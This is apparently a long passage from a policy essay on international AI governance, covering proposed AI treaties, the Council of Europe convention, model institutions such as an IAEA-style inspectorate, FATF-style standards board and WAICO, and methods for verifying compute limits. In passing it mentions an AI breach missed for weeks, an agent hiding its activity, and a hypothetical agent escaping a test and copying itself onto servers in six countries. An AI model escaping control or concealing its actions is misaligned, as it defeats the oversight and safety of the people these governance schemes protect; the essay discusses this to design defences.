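Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, develop the idea in more detail for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their convention would have three aims: to share the benefits of AI, to reduce its global risks, and to make decisions about its future legitimate. They list nine possible protocols:

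- **Benefits:** access to AI tools, using AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and sharing the income from AI.
- **Risks:** public safety, concentration of power, AI that is extremely good at persuasion, and military use.
- **Decisions:** how humanity should decide on future AI developments, and a worldwide discussion of human-level and possibly sentient AI.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to start with the public safety protocol, because the harm could be catastrophic and come within a few years, and every society has an interest in avoiding it. Each party would promise not to allow any AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety unless the international community had authorised it. Parties would also have to admit inspectors.

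The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need licences that met global standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop or run systems whose risk is merely tolerable. States would prohibit systems with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed. Few systems would reach the upper tiers if AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, but if it advanced quickly without reliable controls, even the joint laboratory would have to hold back.

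Unlike a compute threshold, these tiers would not go out of date as algorithms improved, but somebody would have to estimate each system's risk. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most cautious estimates within a "reasonable range". Under this rule, if a scientific panel counted the estimates of the experts most worried about extinction as reasonable, it might have to place every new frontier model in the prohibited tier.

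The two proposals also differ on what the convention itself should contain. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that, to help states agree quickly, it might create little more than a conference of the parties and leave any further institutions to the protocols. Villalobos and Maas want at least a basic system of verification from the start. The more minimal convention would be easier to sign, but it would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk until the safety protocol took effect.

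### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists, though it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The convention binds states, and it treats public authorities more strictly than companies. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice and can change it at any time. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, with the EU doing so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

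Early drafts covered companies directly. Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the United States wanted to regulate only public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate companies. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred a weaker treaty that more countries would join. The weaker terms would make little difference within the EU, where the AI Act would apply anyway.

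The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for catastrophic risk. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. National defence is outside its scope, and so is research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention might therefore apply to an experiment like the one that led to the Medicare breach. A training run on an isolated computer cluster would probably be exempt, even if it produced a very dangerous model.

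No article deals specifically with catastrophic risk. Article 16 requires parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights in proportion to their severity and probability, and to require testing before release "where appropriate". Since life is a human right, a government could read this duty as covering threats of mass death. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but it decides for itself which uses those are. The clause concerns uses of AI, not the training of more capable models.

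The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

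Two years is not unusually long, since the ozone convention took longer. But that convention needed 20 ratifications, and the climate convention got the 50 it needed in under two years. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change much at home. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate to ratify because the conference of the parties could gradually develop common expectations that limit their freedom to regulate, while competitors make no such commitment.

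Turning this convention into a treaty on catastrophic risk would be difficult. The preamble allows for further instruments, but no article requires states to negotiate them. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

### Whether the form is too slow

The main objection to a framework convention is that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before states finish the protocols. Drafters can save time in several ways, each of which shortens a different part of the process.

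Once a protocol exists, it helps to be able to amend it quickly. Scholefield and colleagues note a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. States could not negotiate and ratify amendments at that pace, so they would have to delegate the task, as the EU did when it gave its AI Office a role in revising the AI Act's threshold. In the CIGI proposal, a scientific commission would keep reassessing the risk of different models, so a model could become subject to stricter rules without any change to the protocol.

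The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force for them, which saves time after signature. Syria did this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, and inspectors were in Damascus two weeks before the convention entered into force for it. The Council of Europe's convention has no clause on provisional application.

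Governments have reason to be wary of provisional application. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified. A state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, so it offers little protection against a government that changes its mind. US senators might also object if a president applied a major AI treaty before they voted on it.

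Technical annexes make a treaty's numbers and lists easier to update. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposes a single framework instrument with annexes that governments would negotiate. If a majority could change an annex, one reluctant state could not block an update. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species to the lists. The change takes effect after 90 days, and a party can exempt itself by entering a reservation before then. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of a limit on frontier AI if the United States or China used it.

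The Montreal Protocol allows no such exemption from tighter limits adopted by a two-thirds vote, and these limits normally take effect six months after formal notice. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, algorithms would improve a further 1.7-fold in those six months. A cautious limit could allow for that improvement in advance.

The harder problem is persuading the leading AI powers to accept a vote they might lose. Under the original Montreal rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority that included the hosts of at least half the world's AI chips. The United States hosts more of these chips than any other country, so this rule would make it easier for it to join, but also to block stricter limits.

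None of these methods shortens the negotiation of the first convention and protocol. If states adopted a convention in late 2027 and then moved as fast as they did on ozone, binding limits would take effect in the second half of 2031. At the same threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about sixtyfold by then. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose saving time by developing the convention and its first protocols together and letting a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first. That could work if the group included the United States and China, but if those two countries were ready to accept binding limits, they could make a treaty without waiting for a framework convention.

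## Model institutions: what an international AI body would do

Most proposals give a new international body at least part of the job of applying the limits states agree on. Maas and Villalobos's review, *International AI Institutions* (2023), sorts the proposals into seven groups by function. The table gives an older example of each function and the nearest equivalent for AI.

| Function | Older example | For AI in December 2026 |
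|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN scientific panel |
| Setting norms | OECD | OECD AI Principles; UN Global Dialogue |
| Coordinating regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | China's World AI Cooperation Organization (being set up) |
| Enforcing standards | International Atomic Energy Agency | None |
| Responding to emergencies | World Health Organization | US–China hotline (agreed in September) |
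| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | No joint laboratory for frontier models |
| Sharing benefits | Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines | UN-supported network for AI skills |

Some of these functions require much more of governments than others. A conference requires little more than sending delegates, whereas an inspectorate needs access to laboratories that companies and armies would rather keep closed. States have so far created AI bodies mainly for the less demanding functions.

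### A scientific panel

Governments that disagree about a danger can still share an account of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides one for climate change. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a counterpart for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two of its agencies and its technology office, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The panel's only power is to publish. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a summary report, with thematic briefs when the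 panel thinks they are necessary. Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The IPCC takes five years or more over each main assessment, which would be far too slow for AI. But the IPCC's member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the text later. The AI panel leaves out that step, so governments can treat its findings as opinions they never endorsed.

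The United States distanced itself before the panel had written anything. When the General Assembly appointed the members, a US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. The objection is odd because the panel has no authority, but it suggests how the United States would respond to a body that had some.

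The panel also has less access to evidence than the IPCC, which works mostly from published research on the climate, a physical system that any country can measure. Companies hold much of the best evidence about the frontier models they built, and the panel cannot make them share test results.

Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is sensible for a new body that needs everyone's trust, but it suits catastrophic risk badly because experts disagree most about the outcomes that would matter most. The panel did report that nobody can guarantee control of advanced systems, but under this rule it could not say how likely a disaster is. The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would base its limits on the most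 cautious reasonable estimates, so it would need a panel that published the full range of expert opinion, including minority views.

The General Assembly paired the panel with a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the panel's report on the agenda (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). The Dialogue belongs to the norm-setting group. States exchange views there and may converge on principles, but Magliveras (2026) points out that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can produce binding rules.

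### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has about 180 member states. They meet once a year in a General Conference, which approves the budget, and a 35-member board takes most decisions in between. Members pay compulsory contributions that depend mainly on national income.

The agency's inspections are a form of accounting. A state without nuclear weapons declares what uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit, take measurements, and compare the results with the declaration. They look for a significant shortfall, which for plutonium the agency sets at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. If the board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council.

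In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Simon Chesterman sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the IAEA's bargain, states get help with civilian nuclear technology and in return accept checks that they are not making weapons. Chesterman's agency would spread the benefits of AI and help enforce a few prohibitions, chiefly on fully autonomous weapons and on systems that people cannot control or contain. This bargain might attract countries that other AI initiatives have ignored. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) cites a UN advisory body's finding that the G7 countries were party to all of the prominent initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none.

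Chesterman acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear energy has limits. Nuclear energy involves specific materials that few countries have, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is a loose label for many techniques, and its harmful uses may be inexpensive and easy to hide.

The biggest difference from nuclear inspection is that models can be copied. If someone steals plutonium, an inspector can notice that the accounts no longer balance, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The files of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, so a thief could carry them away on a portable drive. An inspectorate could not use even a perfect register of models to work out how many copies existed.

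The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. The blog Continuations disagrees, arguing that inspectors could keep accounts of advanced chips instead. Both can be right, since chips can be counted much as plutonium is, but counting them works only before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, inspectors would be monitoring chips while the model itself circulated elsewhere.

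The nuclear system also inspects the wrong countries for this purpose. The NPT requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to the sites they choose. With AI, the danger comes from the leading powers. According to The National, the UN panel's preliminary report puts 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. An inspectorate that exempted those two countries would cover only the remaining 10%. The MIRI agreement subjects both to inspection, but only by giving each a veto on its council.

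The IAEA also developed slowly. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957. It settled the terms for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material only in the early 1970s, after the NPT required such inspections. An AI agency that developed at the same speed would begin full inspections in the 2040s.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford University, and his colleagues proposed a way round some of these difficulties in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would check governments and leave the companies to them. It would work roughly as follows:

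1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a state must regulate civilian AI.
2. It audits each state's laws and regulators against the standards, and certifies the states that pass.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state.
4. They may also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified states.

A company in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers no matter how careful it was, so it would have a reason to lobby its government for regulation. Foreign inspectors would not need to see developers' trade secrets.

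Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states supervise their airlines, and national authorities decide how to respond when that supervision is weak. In 2021 the US aviation regulator concluded that Mexico's supervision fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. ICAO itself relies more on disclosure than on punishment. Under Article 38 of its founding convention, a state that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) credits this modest duty with near-universal adoption of the standards.

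A country would find it harder to keep out an AI model than an aircraft, because a model arrives as a download or an online service. Deciding which goods "include" foreign AI would be harder still. If an engineer in an uncertified country used a chatbot to design a car's brake pads, customs officers in the importing country would have no way of knowing. The rule would probably work for AI services that large companies sell openly, but for very little else. Import bans on ordinary goods would also have to qualify for an exception under world trade law.

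AI also poses a different safety problem from aviation. Aviation regulators learn from crashes that each kill at most a few hundred people, and a country can spend two years fixing its oversight while its planes keep flying. Customers can infer from this kind of certification that a regulator is generally competent, but a competent regulator could still approve one catastrophic model. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so the army of a fully certified country could build such a model.

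An international auditor also needs national regulators to audit. The United States has none for frontier AI, but industry leaders have proposed two kinds that could be audited. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei proposed an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

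### A standards board without a treaty

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, Trager (2026) proposes a lighter version, a standards board that he thinks governments could set up within months. He sees little prospect at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, so the board would not need one. Leaders would create it by declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting.

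His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Its assessors examine whether a country's laws and regulators are effective, but do not inspect banks themselves. The FATF puts countries that fail on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Banks that mishandle a risky client face heavy fines and may lose access to dollars, so many stop dealing with blacklisted countries.

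Trager's AI board would work the same way. Its standards might require states to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to make companies accept outside evaluation, and to allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision that could halt the process. Since laws are public, the board could check remotely whether a country had adopted the standards. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. For example, the Netherlands might withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea might withhold memory chips. To learn whether the laws worked in practice, the board would collect data from cloud computing companies and would make information-sharing agreements with the leading developers.

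The proposal's main attraction is speed. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it decides by consensus, and the same practice on an AI board would let any large member delay a standard it disliked. Trager expects the United States and China to join if their trading partners do.

Most of the FATF's force comes from the dollar, and so from one powerful government that wants the system to work. AI has no equivalent. The chip supply chain gives several countries leverage, but the countries that most need restraining are the two largest AI powers, and using chips to discipline either would be a serious political step for a smaller ally. China has lived under American chip controls for years and has begun to replace foreign supplies, which weakens any threat to cut them off. The Australian Institute of International Affairs points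 out that within a year of a tightening of those controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone.

The FATF has also been more lenient with its most powerful members. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on disclosing who really owns a company, yet the country never appeared on the grey list. A 2022 FATF review found that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, but far fewer applied them effectively. When countries apply money-laundering laws poorly, crime continues year after year, but a single AI failure in a well-rated country could be the catastrophe the board was meant to prevent.

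Even so, this seems the easiest of the enforcement models to start, and it could collect information that a stronger body would later need. It could do little against a leading power that had decided to take the risk.

### A joint laboratory

The remaining model has states build advanced AI together. Bilge's draft treaty and the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues both include a joint laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, makes it the centre of the whole system. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

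The consortium would be the only institution in the world that could develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it jointly, enforce a moratorium on everybody else, and share the benefits fairly among themselves. The laboratory would be highly secure and, having no competitors, would put safety first. Companies could go on making narrow AI for particular tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether states would accept the moratorium and what rules would enforce it.

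CERN is the usual precedent for an international AI laboratory. Its member states pay according to national income, and each has one vote in the Council that sets the budget and programme, while a separate committee of scientists evaluates the experiments. Völkerrechtsblog cites CERN as proof that scientific freedom and financial discipline are compatible. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and anyone may build a rival accelerator. A laboratory that held dangerous models would have to keep its results secret, and rival laboratories would have to be prohibited. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check that the only people building superintelligence were being careful.

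Funding and voting would also cause problems. CERN costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while private investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. The United States and China would have to close or take over the most valuable projects of some of their largest companies, then hand the work to a council where, as at CERN, each had the same number of votes as a small country such as Slovakia. They would surely demand more power. If each got a veto, the laboratory could become unable to make decisions. If one of them dominated it, the other members would have funded a monopoly they did not control.

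The International Space Station has a looser arrangement. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the parts it supplied, and the partners agree not to sue one another for damage. This waiver makes sense when accidents are likely to harm only the partners' own equipment and crews. For AI, it would remove one of the few legal reasons to be careful with everyone else's safety.

The consortium depends above all on other institutions, because its monopoly is only as effective as the moratorium, and the moratorium needs inspectors. Without them, the joint laboratory would be another competitor, probably a slow one. A smaller international facility that tested models and did safety research could still be useful, and it would not need a monopoly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes both a proposal for governments to share testing facilities in this way and a call by more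 than 30 political leaders for an international AI agency.

### Emergencies and shared benefits

Emergency response is one of two functions, out of the seven, that get less attention than the others. Nuclear law again provides a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring governments to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. An AI version would fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. It would have to reach beyond governments, because company employees will usually be the first to know about an AI accident.

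They may also not know that an incident has happened, so a duty to notify helps only if someone is also monitoring for incidents. Chernobyl became public two days after the explosion, when workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms. Escaped software has no natural signal like radiation. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for weeks, and an agent that tried to hide its activity might take longer to find.

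The other neglected function is benefit-sharing, which matters to catastrophic risk mainly as an incentive for countries to cooperate. Karim reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network that will help developing countries build AI skills. Völkerrechtsblog proposes adding a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power.

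Sharing technology can spread its dangers along with its benefits. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI body could reduce this problem by giving members access to a model through a supervised service instead of handing over the model's files, because it could switch off the service but could never get the files back.

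### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the only new intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI, focuses mainly on benefit-sharing. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). No G7 or EU country was among them, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and the total has since reached 38.

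The agreement needs three ratifications to come into force. China's legislature approved it in November, the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government's decree accepting it took effect on 26 November, Klerk.ru reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Those two and any third state would be enough. Members have already met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

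Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks together, but its listed functions are mostly about development: matching supply and demand for AI among members, building skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source AI. None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories or restricting model training. WAICO covers only civilian uses, though an Iranian official used the Beijing meeting to condemn American and Israeli military AI.

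Any state may apply to join. The organisation has a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough for a decision if all 26 voted. With only three members, the quorum would be two. Magliveras says one vote could then be enough, but a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His broader worry is still valid, since an organisation that started with three members could for a time be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

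Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, possibly adjusted for their level of development. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's work, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. This income could reduce its dependence on members' contributions, but could also make a body that helps set AI standards partly dependent on AI companies.

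Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles that the UN could hardly ignore, though the functions he lists do not obviously include a power to bind anyone. A Völkerrechtsblog post published eight days after the signing argued that WAICO should have binding safety standards for high-risk AI and the means to monitor compliance, but the agreement its members had signed was much weaker.

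WAICO's membership matters more for catastrophic risk than the work it will do. It gives China and several dozen other states a place to agree on standards without the United States. If they used it to adopt rules on frontier models, China would be bound by rules it had helped to write, which no Western-led body has achieved. But the agreement does not require them to try, and it would be easier to start with a technical standard that suited Chinese exporters.

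### One body or several

WAICO joins many existing international efforts to govern AI. In Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, the former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics lists many of these: an OECD partnership of 46 countries, a G7 process, a travelling series of summits, a network of safety institutes, and the programmes of various UN agencies. Whether states should replace them with a single organisation is an old question.

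In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central body carries more political weight and saves money. It also helps poor countries, which cannot send experts to many separate meetings, and can discourage forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever body has the rules it likes best. But large organisations are slow and hard to reform, and a body that wants every state as a member usually has to weaken its rules. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none.

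Some of the seven functions are also hard to combine in one organisation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress broke it up in 1974 after years of complaints that it put promotion first. An AI organisation that supplied members with computing power and also decided whether their models were safe would face the same temptation. There is a different reason to separate a scientific panel from regulation. If its findings automatically triggered bans, governments would fight over the wording of its reports.

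Völkerrechtsblog proposes a WAICO meant to combine the advantages of both arrangements. It would be a single organisation with specialised sub-bodies, including one for computing resources and one for testing frontier models. Each would have its own protocol and voting rules, and all would answer to the same council. States could join the computing pool without accepting the testing facility. That flexibility would help WAICO grow, but it would bring back the weakness of framework conventions, because the countries with frontier developers could take the benefits and decline the tests.

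The best reason for separate bodies is that their functions need different members. Sharing evidence and benefits is more useful the more countries take part. Enforcement mainly needs the states that host frontier developers or make the chips, and waiting for 193 governments to agree on an inspectorate would delay it without improving safety. A small enforcement body would be less legitimate, since most of the people it protected would have no say in it. To remedy this, the wider body could appoint some of the enforcement body's board or receive its reports.

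An emergency would test the division of labour between institutions more severely than any negotiation. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a company's test and copied itself onto rented servers in six countries. A scientific panel could explain the event in its next brief, and a standards board could ask months later whether the developer's home country had required it to report the escape. Inspectors might help to find the servers. But only the six governments and the cloud companies on their territory could switch them off, and they would need to hear about the escape within hours from someone they trusted. A central organisation or a small emergency office with a staffed telephone line could alert them. The number of institutions would matter much less than whether one of them was already responsible for alerting them and had the contact details and a model of how the agent behaved.

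## Checking and enforcing an AI treaty

An AI treaty could fail because nobody can detect a breach, because the parties cannot agree that one happened, or because they have no lawful response that works. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. In 1992, for example, nuclear inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared the country in breach in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

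Governments are not yet good at detecting breaches of AI agreements. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The planned US–China channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*).

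In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

### Finding and counting chips

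The MIRI agreement would make chips easier to check by gathering them in fewer places. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share fast connections or work together over a network. Governments would keep a register of the chips' types, locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

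Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, while a small firm might have to move its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The figure of 16 is a compromise. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, and very few individuals own one. A lower figure would cover more training but be harder to enforce.

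A limit of 16 H100 chips may be too low to police well. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Electricity use explains much of the difference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, reporting laws and informants.

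Sales records are incomplete. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia's advanced chips to China, the third such order that year. The United States has restricted these exports since 2022 but evidently still cannot account for every chip.

### What the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its work without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

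According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors need to confirm both that an operator's declared work is reported accurately and follows the rules, and that no chips are doing undeclared work. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle be sufficient for verification on its own if fully developed.

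| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip ran | Basic versions are common; secure ones need research and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs research; some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs research and trusted computers for analysis |
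| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Ready, but results are uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Ready, but results are uncertain |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and projects | In use, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer would work like a financial audit. An operator would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun samples on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They would then compare the total of the declared jobs with what the site's power use implies.

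Such an audit would have to be precise. A site running 10,000 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A training run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations would be about 3% of that total, so the power-based estimate would need a smaller error than that to detect it. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

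Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. Their method needs monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The separate centre would examine confidential code and data and release only the answer, such as whether a training run stayed within the limit. Their estimate assumes difficult conditions, in which algorithms may improve quickly and developers can spread training over many small sites.

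They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies want to keep secret. Even after five years of effort, they expect only "limited" verification. The Shenzhen commitment on military decisions is therefore one of the hardest kinds to check.

States would also need to start research on verification methods well before they needed the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that some methods must be developed in stages that cannot run in parallel, so a programme that began after a catastrophe might finish too late. Governments would have some existing research to build on. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

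Inspectors can already check that a chip is switched off. The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off whenever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. This fallback is sensible for a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but others would find it expensive. If the treaty took effect before the technical methods for verifying chip use were ready, companies would have to shut down many useful services or accept foreign inspectors permanently on site.

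Whistleblowers could report what hardware checks miss, including research by a small team. Under the MIRI draft, they and their families could get asylum, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop them from reporting a breach. The draft is weaker on interviews because it lets a researcher's home state supervise the interview, and a scientist is unlikely to describe a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

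### Inspections on the Antarctic model

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and lets its main parties inspect one another's stations. Observers may enter any station at any time without warning, and neither the host nor an international council can refuse them. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted these inspections during the Cold War. Vöneky, a legal scholar in Freiburg, suggested the treaty to Sonntagsblatt as a model for AI, though a less obvious one than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

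The MIRI draft's equivalent is a challenge inspection of a site where someone suspects a breach. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops the United States or China from vetoing an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

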